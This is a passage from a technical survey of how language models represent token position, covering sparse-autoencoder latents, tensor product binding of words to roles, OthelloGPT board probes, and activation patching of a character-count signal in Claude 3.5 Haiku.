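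A test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, has a similar gap. A judge model used short descriptions of neurons to predict whether they would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. A description that omits a dependence on position could still do well on that test, because random passages rarely contain the content it names. The study also included a more demanding test, which simulated neurons token by token. The simulations recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing a neuron. Unmentioned dependence on position could explain part of the shortfall, but so could any other error in a description.

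The wider claim is still disputed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep at each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The group had not yet tested the 90% estimate.

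### Dense latents in Gemma 2

Sun and colleagues have searched most systematically for SAE latents that track position in deeper layers. They examined only dense latents, which they define as those active on more than 10% of tokens, in SAEs with about 16,000 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B. Many researchers had suspected that dense latents were training artifacts, because SAEs are meant to find properties that are rarely present.

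For each dense latent, they projected the activations from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens onto the latent's atom. They then computed the rank correlation between these projections and the distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the input. Rank correlation measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another, even if the relationship isn't linear. A latent counted as positional if its correlation with any of the three distances was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

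Latents that track position in the sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10 of the model's 26 layers, while those that track distance from the start of the input appeared throughout. In OPT, too, positional neurons rose and fell in the first third of the network and again in the rest, with weaker patterns the second time. However, the latents that track distance from the start of the input need not share one direction across layers. Sun and colleagues compared the subspaces spanned by dense latents in different layers and found one stable subspace in layers 0 to 4 and a different one in layers 10 to 22.

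A threshold of 0.4 corresponds to only 16% of the variance in the ranks, so a latent can qualify even if most of its variation has another source. The search also misses latents tied to a band in the middle of a text. For example, a latent active only from position 413 to position 612 depends entirely on position, but its rank correlation with position is zero because the band is centered in the 1,024-position text. Latents for narrow bands would not enter the analysis at all, because a band must cover more than 102 positions to make a latent dense. The position latents at GPT-2's input were mostly tied to bands. Sun and colleagues' results are therefore evidence that Gemma's SAEs contain latents that rise or fall steadily with distance, but they do little to show whether banded latents exist as well.

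In the researchers' layer 5 examples of tracking, latent 4341 activates at the beginnings of sentences, latent 8680 at the beginnings of paragraphs, and latent 697 according to distance into the input. Latent 8680 is also the published example of a direction that does not respond to newlines inserted as formatting. This check covers a single latent and rules out only the alternative explanation that the latent detects the newline character.

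### Two latents for one line

Most dense latents come in pairs whose atoms point in almost opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measured this with the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

where $w_i$ is the vector that the encoder uses to detect latent $i$, and $d_i$ is its atom. If both cosines are −0.95, the score is about 0.9. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but the researchers checked that the high scores came from opposed ones. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

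Pairs arise because a latent's activation cannot be negative. Suppose that the model represents progress through a text as a quantity $q$ that rises from −1 at the start to +1 at the end. An SAE can represent this with two latents whose activations are

$$f_1 = \max(0, q), \qquad f_2 = \max(0, -q),$$

and whose atoms are $d$ and $-d$. Their contributions add up to $q\,d$ at every position. Someone who studied the latents one at a time would find one for late positions and one for early positions, although the model has only a single line. A count of position latents can therefore be up to twice the number of position directions.

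Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the model or from SAE training. At layer 25, they took the dense latents of one SAE, removed the subspace spanned by their atoms from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, although it should have learned some along the remaining directions if SAE training tended to produce them from any data. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, the SAE trained on the remainder still had many dense latents. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

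This is good evidence that the dense signal in layer 25 comes from the model, but only indirect evidence about position. Layer 25 is the last layer. About 40% of its dense latents point largely along directions with little direct effect on the predicted token, and another 20% promote or suppress tokens that start with a particular letter. But the sentence and paragraph latents are concentrated in the first ten layers. Running the same experiment at layer 5 would show whether position also gives rise to dense latents there.

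Even if the subspace is real, its individual latents may not match the model's features. Dense latents are active together so often that SAE training only weakly favors one set of directions over another that spans the same subspace. Sun and colleagues mention this as a possible reason that sentence-tracking and paragraph-tracking latents are hard to tell apart. A single latent might track a mix of both.

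### What the correlations leave open

The correlations describe projections onto atoms, not the activations of the latents. Sun and colleagues chose projections because they think the direction itself may carry position even when the signal is too weak to activate the latent. With atoms of length one, the projection of an activation $x$ is

$$d_i^\top x = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\, d_i^\top d_j + d_i^\top b_{\text{dec}} + d_i^\top \varepsilon,$$

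where $\varepsilon$ is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Only $f_i$ is the latent's own activation, and the sum contains traces of every other active latent whose atom is not at right angles to this one. Imagine a latent that responds only to verbs, with an atom that has a cosine of 0.3 with the atom of a strong position latent. If the position latent's activation rises from 0 to 20 over the text, the projection for the verb latent drifts upwards by 6. It could then pass the test as a position latent, although its own activation has nothing to do with position.

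Projections can thus reveal that a direction in the residual stream varies with position. But determining whether the SAE has isolated position in a latent would require the same correlations for the activations $f_i$, or better, the position share of each latent.

The distances are correlated with content. Sentences tend to begin with capital letters, pronouns and words such as "However", so a latent for any of these will correlate with distance from the last full stop. The sentence-tracking latent in layer 5 also responds more strongly to topic sentences, which suggests that it doesn't measure only distance. Some latents met the criteria both for position and for a class that responds to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Sun and colleagues counted these as position latents in the chart of latents by layer because they had more confidence in the position test. The chart may therefore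 overstate the number of position latents in early layers, where both classes are common.

Comparing the same word at different distances from the last full stop could separate position from content. Running the model on random tokens, as Song and Zhong did for BLOOM, could also separate them, but only for distance from the start of the input, because random tokens don't form sentences.

The middle layers contain dense latents that can look like position latents in a single text. They fire on long unbroken runs of tokens, and the active member of an opposed pair often changes when the subject changes. One pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test these interpretations, Sun and colleagues added each latent's direction while the model generated text and had another language model judge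 which latent's example passages the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs with the best results, the judge was undecided in 2 to 5% of cases when the example passages came from the same text, and in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts.

Such latents may mark which of several topics is current, where the topics themselves vary from text to text. The researchers cannot rule out that the latents instead represent some general property that is hard to name. If they do mark the current topic, neither "position" nor any fixed content label would describe them correctly.

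### Waves in GPT-2's average activations

Sun and colleagues' test detects steady trends, so it would miss a signal that rises and falls along the text. A 2025 forum study looked for patterns of any shape by training a TopK SAE on each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 small and plotting the mean activation of the latents at each of the 1,024 positions. In most layers the mean rose and fell twice between the beginning and the end, but in layers 1 to 3 it did so four times.

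The position embeddings form a spiral with about two turns, so one would expect them to produce two oscillations. To test this, the author set the position embeddings to zero in one run and shuffled them among the 1,024 positions in another. The waves vanished both times. If they had come from certain kinds of content usually appearing at certain indices, they should have remained, because the texts were the same. Both changes also raised the model's loss, so some of the effect could come from disrupted processing in general. Shuffling is the more convincing control because it removed the waves while damaging the model less than zeroing did.

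The author speculates that the four oscillations in layers 1 to 3 come from a separate set of position features in early layers, which would occupy a different subspace from the other features and somehow double the frequency. The evidence for two sets is that, in another group of SAEs for GPT-2, some early-layer latents have high activations and others have low ones. The author acknowledges that this split could instead come from latents for single tokens.

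Opposed pairs would offer a simpler explanation. If the model represents position as a wave $\cos\theta$ and an SAE encodes it with two opposed latents, their activations add up to

$$\max(0, \cos\theta) + \max(0, -\cos\theta) = |\cos\theta|,$$

which peaks twice in every cycle. Two turns of the spiral would then produce four peaks in the mean activation without any change in how the model represents position. Sun and colleagues found opposed pairs in an SAE for GPT-2's layer 11, but this account would also have to explain why the doubling occurs only in layers 1 to 3. Comparing the individual latents in those layers with their neighbours in layers 0 and 4 could test it.

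The SAEs are another source of uncertainty, because the author trained them on texts of 128 tokens. Seven eighths of each curve therefore lies beyond the training length, where Chughtai and Lau saw position latents at GPT-2's input fire again at the wrong positions. The shuffle control does not remove this problem, because shuffling the position embeddings would also disrupt the regular order of any errors caused by unfamiliar embeddings.

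An average over all latents also cannot show how position is distributed among them. The same wave could come from a few dozen latents that respond only to position, or from thousands of content latents whose activations each rise and fall slightly along the text. Position would be cleanly separated from content in the first case and thoroughly mixed with it in the second. Plotting each latent separately, for the same tokens at different positions, would distinguish the two cases.

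## When position and content are multiplied rather than added

Each activation in the previous sections belonged to one token, which has one position. A model may also have to represent several tokens in a single vector. In "the actor will see the chef.", for example, the vector at the full stop can represent both people and that the actor does the seeing. Such a vector has to record which content fills which position, and adding separate position and content vectors cannot do this.

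### Why a sum loses the order

Take a network that must store the sequence 2, 1, 7 in one vector, with a vector $e$ for each number and a vector $p$ for each place. Adding everything up gives

$$(e_2 + p_1) + (e_1 + p_2) + (e_7 + p_3).$$

The sequence 2, 7, 1 gives $(e_2 + p_1) + (e_7 + p_2) + (e_1 + p_3)$. Any reordering of these numbers adds the same six vectors, so the total is the same. The position vectors contribute the same amount to every sequence of three numbers, so their contribution depends only on the sequence's length. GPT-2's input avoids this problem because each token has its own vector, which includes only one position vector.

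One remedy is to give every pair, such as "1 in second place", its own vector. Zhang and McCoy (2026) object in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that this takes far too many vectors for natural language, where many words can fill many grammatical slots. It also doesn't capture how the pairs are related, for example that "actor" as a subject and "actor" as an object involve the same word.

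Another remedy is to multiply each content vector by a matrix specific to its slot before adding. If the matrices for the last two slots are $A$ and $B$, the last two numbers of 2, 1, 7 contribute $A e_1 + B e_7$, while those of 2, 7, 1 contribute $A e_7 + B e_1$, and these sums are generally different. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call this additive matrix binding and point out that attention does something similar, since each head multiplies the vectors it moves by its own matrices. A previous-token head, for example, could write into its own slot.

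### Binding and unbinding

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a more general scheme in 1990, the tensor product representation. It describes a structure as a set of fillers (the contents) in roles (the positions), and gives each filler a vector $f$ and each role a vector $r$. Binding multiplies the two into a matrix, $f r^\top$, whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the product of the $a$-th number in $f$ and the $b$-th number in $r$. The whole structure is the sum of these matrices:

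$$E = \sum_j f_j\, r_j^\top .$$

The scheme therefore multiplies within each pair and adds across pairs.

The two sequences above differ only in their last two places, so a small example can leave out the 2. Let the fillers be $f_1 = (1,2)$ and $f_7 = (2,1)$, and the roles $r_{\text{2nd}} = (1,0)$ and $r_{\text{3rd}} = (1,1)$. Then

$$E_{1,7} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad E_{7,1} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

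The first column is (3, 3) for both sequences because it is the sum of the two fillers, which doesn't depend on their order. The second column differs between the two sequences.

Unbinding recovers the filler in a given role. It uses a vector $u$ for each role, whose dot product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with every other role's. Here $u_{\text{2nd}} = (1,-1)$ and $u_{\text{3rd}} = (0,1)$. Multiplying $E_{1,7}$ by $u_{\text{2nd}}$ gives $(3-2,\; 3-1) = (1,2)$, the vector for 1, and multiplying it by $u_{\text{3rd}}$ gives $(2,1)$, the vector for 7. With $E_{7,1}$ the two results are swapped. Multiplying $E_{1,7}$ by the role vector $r_{\text{2nd}}$ instead would give $(3,3)$, the sum of both fillers, because the two role vectors are not at right angles.

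Exact unbinding requires linearly independent role vectors, so there can be no more roles than role dimensions. GPT-2's 1,024 position vectors lie in about a dozen dimensions, so they could not all serve as exact roles. A model could still use this method to distinguish a few places or grammatical slots exactly, or many positions approximately.

A network's activation is a list of numbers rather than a matrix, so Zhang and McCoy allow any linear map from the matrix to the activation:

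$$h = W\,\mathrm{vec}(E) + b ,$$

where vec writes the entries of $E$ as one long list. For a fixed role $j$, the contribution $W\,\mathrm{vec}(f r_j^\top)$ is a linear function of $f$, so it equals $A_j f$ for some matrix $A_j$. With this map, the tensor product becomes a form of additive matrix binding.

### Small networks that store a sequence

Recurrent networks are well suited to testing the scheme because they read tokens one at a time and keep everything in one vector. *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018) introduced a test that fits a tensor product to a trained network's vectors and measures how well it approximates them.

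Zhang and McCoy applied it to six networks, one for each combination of three recurrent designs (a plain one and two gated ones, GRU and LSTM) and two tasks, copying and reversing. The inputs were sequences of six numbers from a vocabulary of 20. In each network, an encoder compressed the sequence into one vector, and a decoder wrote the output from that vector. All six networks performed their tasks perfectly. Zhang and McCoy then trained the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ to match the encoder's final vector, given only the list of number-place pairs.

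The fitted products explained 93.85% of the variance ($R^2$) on average. When the researchers gave the decoder the fitted vector instead of the real one, it still produced the whole sequence correctly 99.97% of the time. For the plain network that reversed sequences, the fit explained only 83% of the variance, yet every output was correct, so the decoder's outputs evidently did not depend on what the fit had missed.

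Because all the sequences had six numbers, the second place from the left was always the fifth from the right, so the fit could not show whether the networks represented position from the left or the right. A companion study, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), varied the length from one to six. For GRUs trained to reverse letters, roles counted from both ends gave at least 99.98% accuracy in ten repetitions. Roles counted from the left did poorly, and so did giving every letter the same role. Using the same role for every letter did work for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the input order is irrelevant. A good fit therefore depends on which positions the task requires the network to store.

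In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás and Manning (2024) found that small gated networks trained to repeat a sequence marked each position by an order of magnitude rather than a direction. Decimal notation is similar, since 2.17 and 2.71 lie on the same number line and differ only in the scales of the 1 and the 7. This finding seems at first to conflict with the results above. Larger networks also had linear representations.

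A magnitude-based code is still a tensor product, with role vectors that are just the numbers 1, 0.1 and 0.01. But these roles are not linearly independent, so no linear unbinding exists, and a decoder has to identify and subtract the largest component before it can read the next. This may be why linear probes did badly on some of Zhang and McCoy's networks even where the tensor product fitted well. In the GRU that reversed sequences, a trained probe identified the first number only 58.7% of the time, although the decoder produced 99.96% of sequences correctly from the fitted vector. An SAE trained on a purely magnitude-based code could learn one latent for each number, with position affecting only how strongly the latent fires.

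### Sentences in language models

Zhang and McCoy's second test used 29,645 sentences of the form "the *subject* will *verb* the *object*", built from five verbs and 77 occupations that served as both subjects and objects. They fitted products with three roles to vectors from three embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for search, and from three language models. The language model vectors came from the final layer at the closing full stop. On unseen sentences, $R^2$ was 0.90 to 0.94 for the embedding models but only 0.64 to 0.74 for the language models.

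The three words completely determine each language model vector, so unless the fitting procedure failed, whatever a sum of three word-role vectors leaves out must depend on particular combinations of words, such as a specific subject with a specific object. Such combinations may account for up to a third of the variance in these vectors. Zhang and McCoy suggest another reason for the lower values for language models, which is that training does not explicitly optimise the vector at the full stop to represent a sentence.

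A high $R^2$ would not prove that the pairs share factors either. In the sentence experiments, the filler vectors had at least 128 dimensions for 82 words, and the role vectors had four dimensions for three roles. With that many dimensions, the products for all the word-role pairs can be linearly independent. $W$ can then map each product to any vector, so the fitted formula can reproduce a table with an unrelated entry for every pair. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their own fits.

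Withholding some pairs can distinguish a lookup table from a true product. A table has no entry for "professor as subject" if that pair was withheld, while a true product can build it from "professor" in other roles and "subject" with other words. Zhang and McCoy withheld seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. For the embedding models, $R^2$ averaged 0.95 on sentences with a withheld pair, against 0.97 on other unseen sentences. In a similar test on the recurrent networks, the decoder averaged 94% accuracy, with a low of 82% for the GRU that copied sequences.

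McCoy and colleagues set a stricter standard for such tests by withholding several pairs at once. If a fit captures which letters are present and where all the familiar pairs belong, a single unfamiliar pair can be placed by elimination, without any product, because only one letter and one place remain. With $n$ unfamiliar pairs, guessing succeeds with a probability of $1/n!$, or one in six for three pairs. If Zhang and McCoy drew their number sequences at random, about 88% of those with a withheld pair would have had exactly one, so the recurrent-network result falls short of this standard. When McCoy and colleagues tested small networks and seven language models this way, most fits did far better than guessing. The exceptions were a small transformer trained to interleave letters and the language model GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic. These tests are the best evidence that the pairs are built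 from shared parts.

GPT-OSS-20b also uses this structure. McCoy and colleagues gave the model "the economists stopped the polite tourists", subtracted the fitted vectors for "polite" as a modifier of the object, and added those for "polite" as a modifier of the subject. The model then usually behaved as if the input had been "the polite economists stopped the tourists". The average success rate was 90.3% across 31 kinds of edit to contents or roles in arithmetic, logic, code and language.

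A "role" can mean a grammatical role or a position in the sentence. In Zhang and McCoy's template, the subject is always the second word and the object the sixth, so each grammatical role is also an absolute position. McCoy and colleagues separated the two by using sentences of varying structure. Roles defined by a word's position counted from both ends fitted the vectors at full stops consistently better than grammatical roles did, which suggests that those vectors mainly store word order.

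### Building an SAE from the product

Zhang and McCoy show that a fitted product can be turned into an SAE without further training. The latent for word $w$ in role $j$ takes three steps:

1. Undo the linear map, $\mathrm{vec}(\hat E) = W^+(h-b)$, where $W^+$ is an approximate inverse of $W$.
2. Unbind the role, $\hat E u_j$, to get an estimate of its filler.
3. Take the dot product of that estimate with the word's vector $f_w$.

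Each step is linear, so the steps combine into one encoder vector and one bias for each latent. The latent's activation is the result of applying them, or zero if that result is negative. The decoder is the approximate inverse of the encoder. With 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs, the SAE has 159 latents, one for each word-role pair.

In the numerical example, there would be four latents:

| Sequence | 1 in 2nd place | 7 in 2nd place | 1 in 3rd place | 7 in 3rd place |
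|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 2, 7, 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The correct latents have the highest values, but all four are active because the vectors for 1 and 7 are similar. Lowering every bias by 4 would leave only the correct ones active. Zhang and McCoy's construction doesn't include such a threshold or any other limit on the number of active latents.

They compared these SAEs with two trained ones: a TopK SAE, which learned its latents without labels, and a supervised SAE, which had one latent assigned to each pair and an extra training term that rewarded it for matching. The quality score is the probability that a latent fires more strongly on a random sentence with its pair than on a random sentence without it, counting ties as half, so chance is 50%.

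| Model | $R^2$: TopK | $R^2$: supervised | $R^2$: from product | Quality: TopK | Quality: supervised | Quality: from product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 72.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 92.6% | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 80.8% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94.1% | 99.8% | 94.9% |
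| OLMo-2-13B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 94.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 97.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The SAEs built from the product reconstruct nearly as well as the trained ones. In the language models, they do much better than the product itself. For Qwen3-8B, the product's $R^2$ was 0.71 and the SAE's was 0.99. The product uses only the three words, whereas the SAE receives the activation itself and can freely set the amount of each of 159 directions. The SAE's high $R^2$ therefore shows that 159 directions capture almost all the variation within this template, but not that three active latents would be enough.

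The low quality of some TopK SAEs is also hard to interpret. They had between 1,024 and 4,096 latents for 159 pairs, and the quality score averages over all the latents. Zhang and McCoy chose the TopK SAEs for language models by quality score but those for embedding models by their balance of sparsity and reconstruction, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups.

### What a list of pairs hides

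In the theory of sparse dictionaries, an SAE learns conjunctive latents because they reduce the number of active latents. There is a stronger reason when one vector holds a whole sentence. If the SAE had latents only for words and roles, "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" would activate the same ones (*actor*, *chef*, *see*, *subject*, *verb* and *object*). The decoder would then reconstruct both sentences identically, unless the activation strengths encoded the order. An SAE with a linear decoder therefore needs latents for word-role pairs here, and these conjunctions would accurately describe the activation.

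They would also be an incomplete description. The 159 latents come from 82 words and three roles, but nothing in the dictionary shows that "actor as subject" and "actor as object" involve the same word. In the product, a word with vector $f$ has the atom $A_{\text{subj}} f$ as a subject and $A_{\text{obj}} f$ as an object. If the two matrices rotate $f$ in very different directions, the two atoms for "actor" can be orthogonal, and comparing cosines would not reveal the connection. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features.

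They propose to look for a single linear transformation that pairs up many of them. With only 77 nouns and thousands of dimensions, a transformation that matches all the subject atoms to object atoms is easy to find even if the two sets are unrelated. A convincing test would fit the transformation on some nouns and check it on the rest. Zhang and McCoy's construction goes from known factors to latents, so it does not show how to recover the factors from an SAE trained on ordinary text.

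The missing connection can cause practical problems. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token, so that toxic content can appear along one direction for the current word and another for the previous word. Suppressing only one direction may leave the other to influence the output. They also point out that some pairs may be too rare for an SAE to learn. A model that multiplies could still represent such a pair, but the SAE would have no latent for it.

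The quality scores don't measure whether an SAE has separated word from role, because every concept on Zhang and McCoy's list of correct concepts is a pair of the two. A perfect score means that the latents track these conjunctions, but a latent can come close to one without doing so. For example, a latent that fires equally for "actor" in either role would have a quality of about 99.4% when scored as a latent for "actor as subject". It fires on every sentence that contains that pair, and among the other sentences it fires only on the one in 77 that has "actor" as the object. Its score is higher than the average for the SAEs built from the product for OLMo-2-13B and Qwen3-8B.

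The linear probes that Zhang and McCoy built from the same products provide a better check, and they use essentially the same directions as the latents. For each sentence, a probe picks the highest-scoring of 77 possible subjects. If the scores didn't depend on role, the probe would confuse subject and object and be right only about half the time. The probes identified subjects correctly 99.7% of the time in Qwen3-8B and 89.6% in ModernBERT, so the directions distinguish the roles.

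### Squares and pieces in an Othello model

The same question arises for a model that stores a whole game board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million transcripts of Othello games. The model receives only lists of moves and predicts which moves are legal next, but earlier work had shown that linear probes can read the board from its activations. For each of the 64 squares, a probe has one direction for "empty", one for "current player's piece" and one for "opponent's piece". Each direction has 512 numbers, so the 192 directions have 98,304 parameters in total.

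Lee and colleagues replaced this list with a probe that treats squares as roles and the three labels as fillers. It maps the activation $h$ linearly to a matrix $B$ and scores label $c$ on square $s$ as

$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B f_c .$$

With 52 dimensions for squares and two for labels, this probe needs 56,582 parameters and also reaches 99% accuracy.

However, much of the saving comes from removing redundancy in the linear probes. A probe's choice among three labels does not change if all three scores rise by the same amount, so each square needs only two independent directions. Removing this redundancy alone would reduce the linear probes to 128 directions and 65,536 parameters, accounting for nearly four fifths of the saving. The rest comes from representing 64 squares in 52 dimensions.

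Lee and colleagues used a standard low-rank approximation to compress the linear probes to about the same number of parameters as the product probe, and accuracy fell to 85%. This suggests that the product form fits better than generic compression, although they trained the product probe to classify squares, while the low-rank method only approximates a matrix.

The 99% accuracy is weak evidence of structure, because a product probe also reached 99% on random codes with no shared factors. Lee and colleagues made these codes by giving every square-label pair a random vector and representing each board as the sum of its 64 vectors. The learned square vectors are better evidence. For OthelloGPT, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were its neighbours on the board, far more than for the random codes. Distances in rows and columns explained 54% of the variance in similarity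 between square vectors, compared with 24% for the random codes.

The interventions tested whether the model uses the directions the probe finds. The researchers took a board, chose a piece to flip or remove, and calculated which moves would then be legal. They then took the difference between the products for the new and old labels, $r_s(f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})^\top$, mapped it back to activation space, and added it at every layer for the latest move. On 1,000 held-out test cases, the model's predicted moves matched the legal moves of the altered board with almost no errors, even after edits to several squares. These results are for well-tuned edits, since the researchers tried a range of strengths for each case.

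Edits using the ordinary linear probes worked about as well, so the interventions show that these directions affect the model's predictions, but not that a product describes them better than a list of 192 directions. Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT itself computes tensor products. The factors are also not unique, because many different pairs of square and label vectors would give identical scores. Using the probe requires knowing in advance that the board consists of squares and labels, just as the sentence experiments require a list of roles. Such lists are available for a board game or a fixed template, but not for ordinary text.

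### When separate subspaces are enough

Transformers store some things together without multiplying them. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes that ran side by side. Each token encoded one output from every process, but the model received only a token number from 0 to 431. To predict the next token, it had to estimate the hidden state of each process.

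Storing the product of these estimates would give a joint estimate for every combination of states, which takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions. Storing them separately takes two dimensions for each process, or ten in total. Separate storage loses no information if the processes are conditionally independent, meaning that once the tokens are known, learning the state of one process doesn't help predict the states of the others.

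The trained models represented the five processes separately. Eleven dimensions captured 95% of the variance in their activations, and the processes occupied nearly orthogonal subspaces. Models with 480 dimensions, which had ample room for the joint representation, gave similar results. The researchers then broke the independence between the processes by replacing some tokens with random ones. The models still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions early in training, but used more dimensions later if the noise was strong enough to make the joint estimate useful.

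These results are compatible with the fits to sentences because the tasks differ. Each of the five processes always has exactly one state and its own subspace, so the model never has to record which state belongs to which process. In a sentence, the same noun can be the subject or the object, so the model has to record which it is. By the same reasoning, a token's own position and identity can stay in separate subspaces as long as they provide independent information for predicting the text, but a vector that summarises several tokens needs some form of binding.

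## Changing position inside a model and watching its output

An intervention can test whether a model uses the position information found in its activations. The test is needed because that information could be a by-product of some other computation, and later layers could ignore it. Researchers change the supposed position signal while the model runs, keep the text the same, and look at the output. If position is separable from content, only position-dependent behaviour should change.

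### How patching works

The usual method, activation patching, needs two inputs: an original, and a counterfactual that differs from it in a chosen way.

1. Run the model on the counterfactual and store the activation at one layer and token.
2. Run the model on the original, and put the stored activation in place of the one at that layer and token.
3. Let the remaining layers run as normal, and compare the output with that of an unpatched run.

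In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) mention an argument for this method: the model produces the inserted values on some input, which isn't true of noise or zeros.

Replacing the whole vector transfers position and content together. Subspace patching replaces only part of it. If the columns of $V$ are directions of length one, at right angles to each other, that span the supposed position subspace, the patched activation is

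$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + VV^\top (h' - h),$$

where $h$ comes from the original and $h'$ from the counterfactual. The result matches $h'$ inside the subspace and $h$ outside it.

Replacing an activation's coordinates in the position subspace with those from a counterfactual swaps position cleanly only if content adds nothing inside that subspace. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Position adds only to the first, while each unit of content adds 0.6 to the first and 0.8 to the second. An original with position 3 and content 1 is (3.6, 0.8), and a counterfactual with position −1 and content 4 is (1.4, 3.2). Replacing the original's first coordinate with the counterfactual's gives (1.4, 0.8), which is what position 0.8 and content 1 would produce. The patch moves position from 3 to 0.8 instead of −1 because the counterfactual's first coordinate also includes some of its content.

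Researchers can choose the subspace by averaging activations at each position and using the directions in which the averages differ, or by learning a mask that selects directions from a fixed list, such as principal components or SAE latents. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the directions themselves, adjusting them until the swap produces the output a hypothesis predicts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis.

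### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of a position signal of this kind. It investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, such as source code or archived emails. In the main example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current one has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. That is too long for the line, though "tin" would fit, so the model should predict a newline.

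Position here means the number of characters since the last newline. The model has to work out this structural position from content, because tokens arrive as numbers with no indication of their length. It must learn each token's length and add up the lengths.

To study the character count, the researchers removed the newlines from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The same word then appears at different counts in different versions, which separates the count from most of the content that normally goes with it. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, with a dictionary of 10 million latents. They averaged each latent's activation at every count and found ten whose activation rose and fell smoothly with the count. One was active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. At most counts two were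 active, and the ranges were wider further along the line.

These latents cover successive parts of a smooth curve. The researchers averaged the layer 2 activations at each of the 150 counts. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance between these averages, which formed a twisting curve in that six-dimensional space. A reconstruction from only the ten latents followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions. This fits the theory of sparse dictionaries, which suggests that a dictionary will use a few broad latents when two can be active at once.

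A linear probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 after layer 1, although the model does not represent the count along a straight line. A probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of the representation's shape. The model's count is also inexact. Probes trained to pick one of the 150 counts had a typical error of five characters.

### Removing and replacing the count

Gurnee and colleagues first deleted the count by setting the main directions of the averaged activations to zero at a single early layer. They compared the effect with that of deleting a random subspace of the same size. The model's loss rose substantially only where the next token was a newline. Predictions of ordinary words barely got worse, so the experiment tests both requirements for separability. The researchers caution that a subspace found this way could also hold other features in superposition. They think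 this is less likely here because superposition suits rare features, and the count is active on nearly every token.

Then they replaced the count with another. In the aluminum example, they changed the activation $a$ to

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c ,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation over all tokens at count $c$, and tried a range of values for $c$. They did this at three adjacent early layers and for the last two tokens, since both carried the count. Without any intervention, the model gave the newline a probability of 0.79. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to alter whether it broke the line.

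The formula keeps $a - \mu_{42}$, everything that distinguishes this token from the average token at its count, so the word and the topic should be preserved. The averages could still contain some content. A token at count 3 cannot be more than three characters long, so $\mu_3$ partly represents short tokens. Count 140 occurs only in texts with lines at least 140 characters wide, so $\mu_{140}$ may include information about line width. Averaging over tokens of one length, in texts of one line width, would show whether this matters. Another test is to make the same swap where the next word fits on the line at either count. If the swap changes only position, the predicted word should stay the same.

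The count is useful only when compared with the line width, which the model represents on the newline tokens. Gurnee and colleagues report that the residual-stream directions for a count and for the same line width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. Certain attention heads multiply the two by their query and key matrices, which brings the cosine close to 1. Each count then best matches a slightly larger width, so these heads attend strongly to the previous newline when the line is nearly full. The gap between the count and its best-matching width differs across heads. One head alone would respond almost equally to 5 and to 17 remaining characters, but the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes the two. The researchers also deleted and replaced this estimate of the remaining characters, with similar results.

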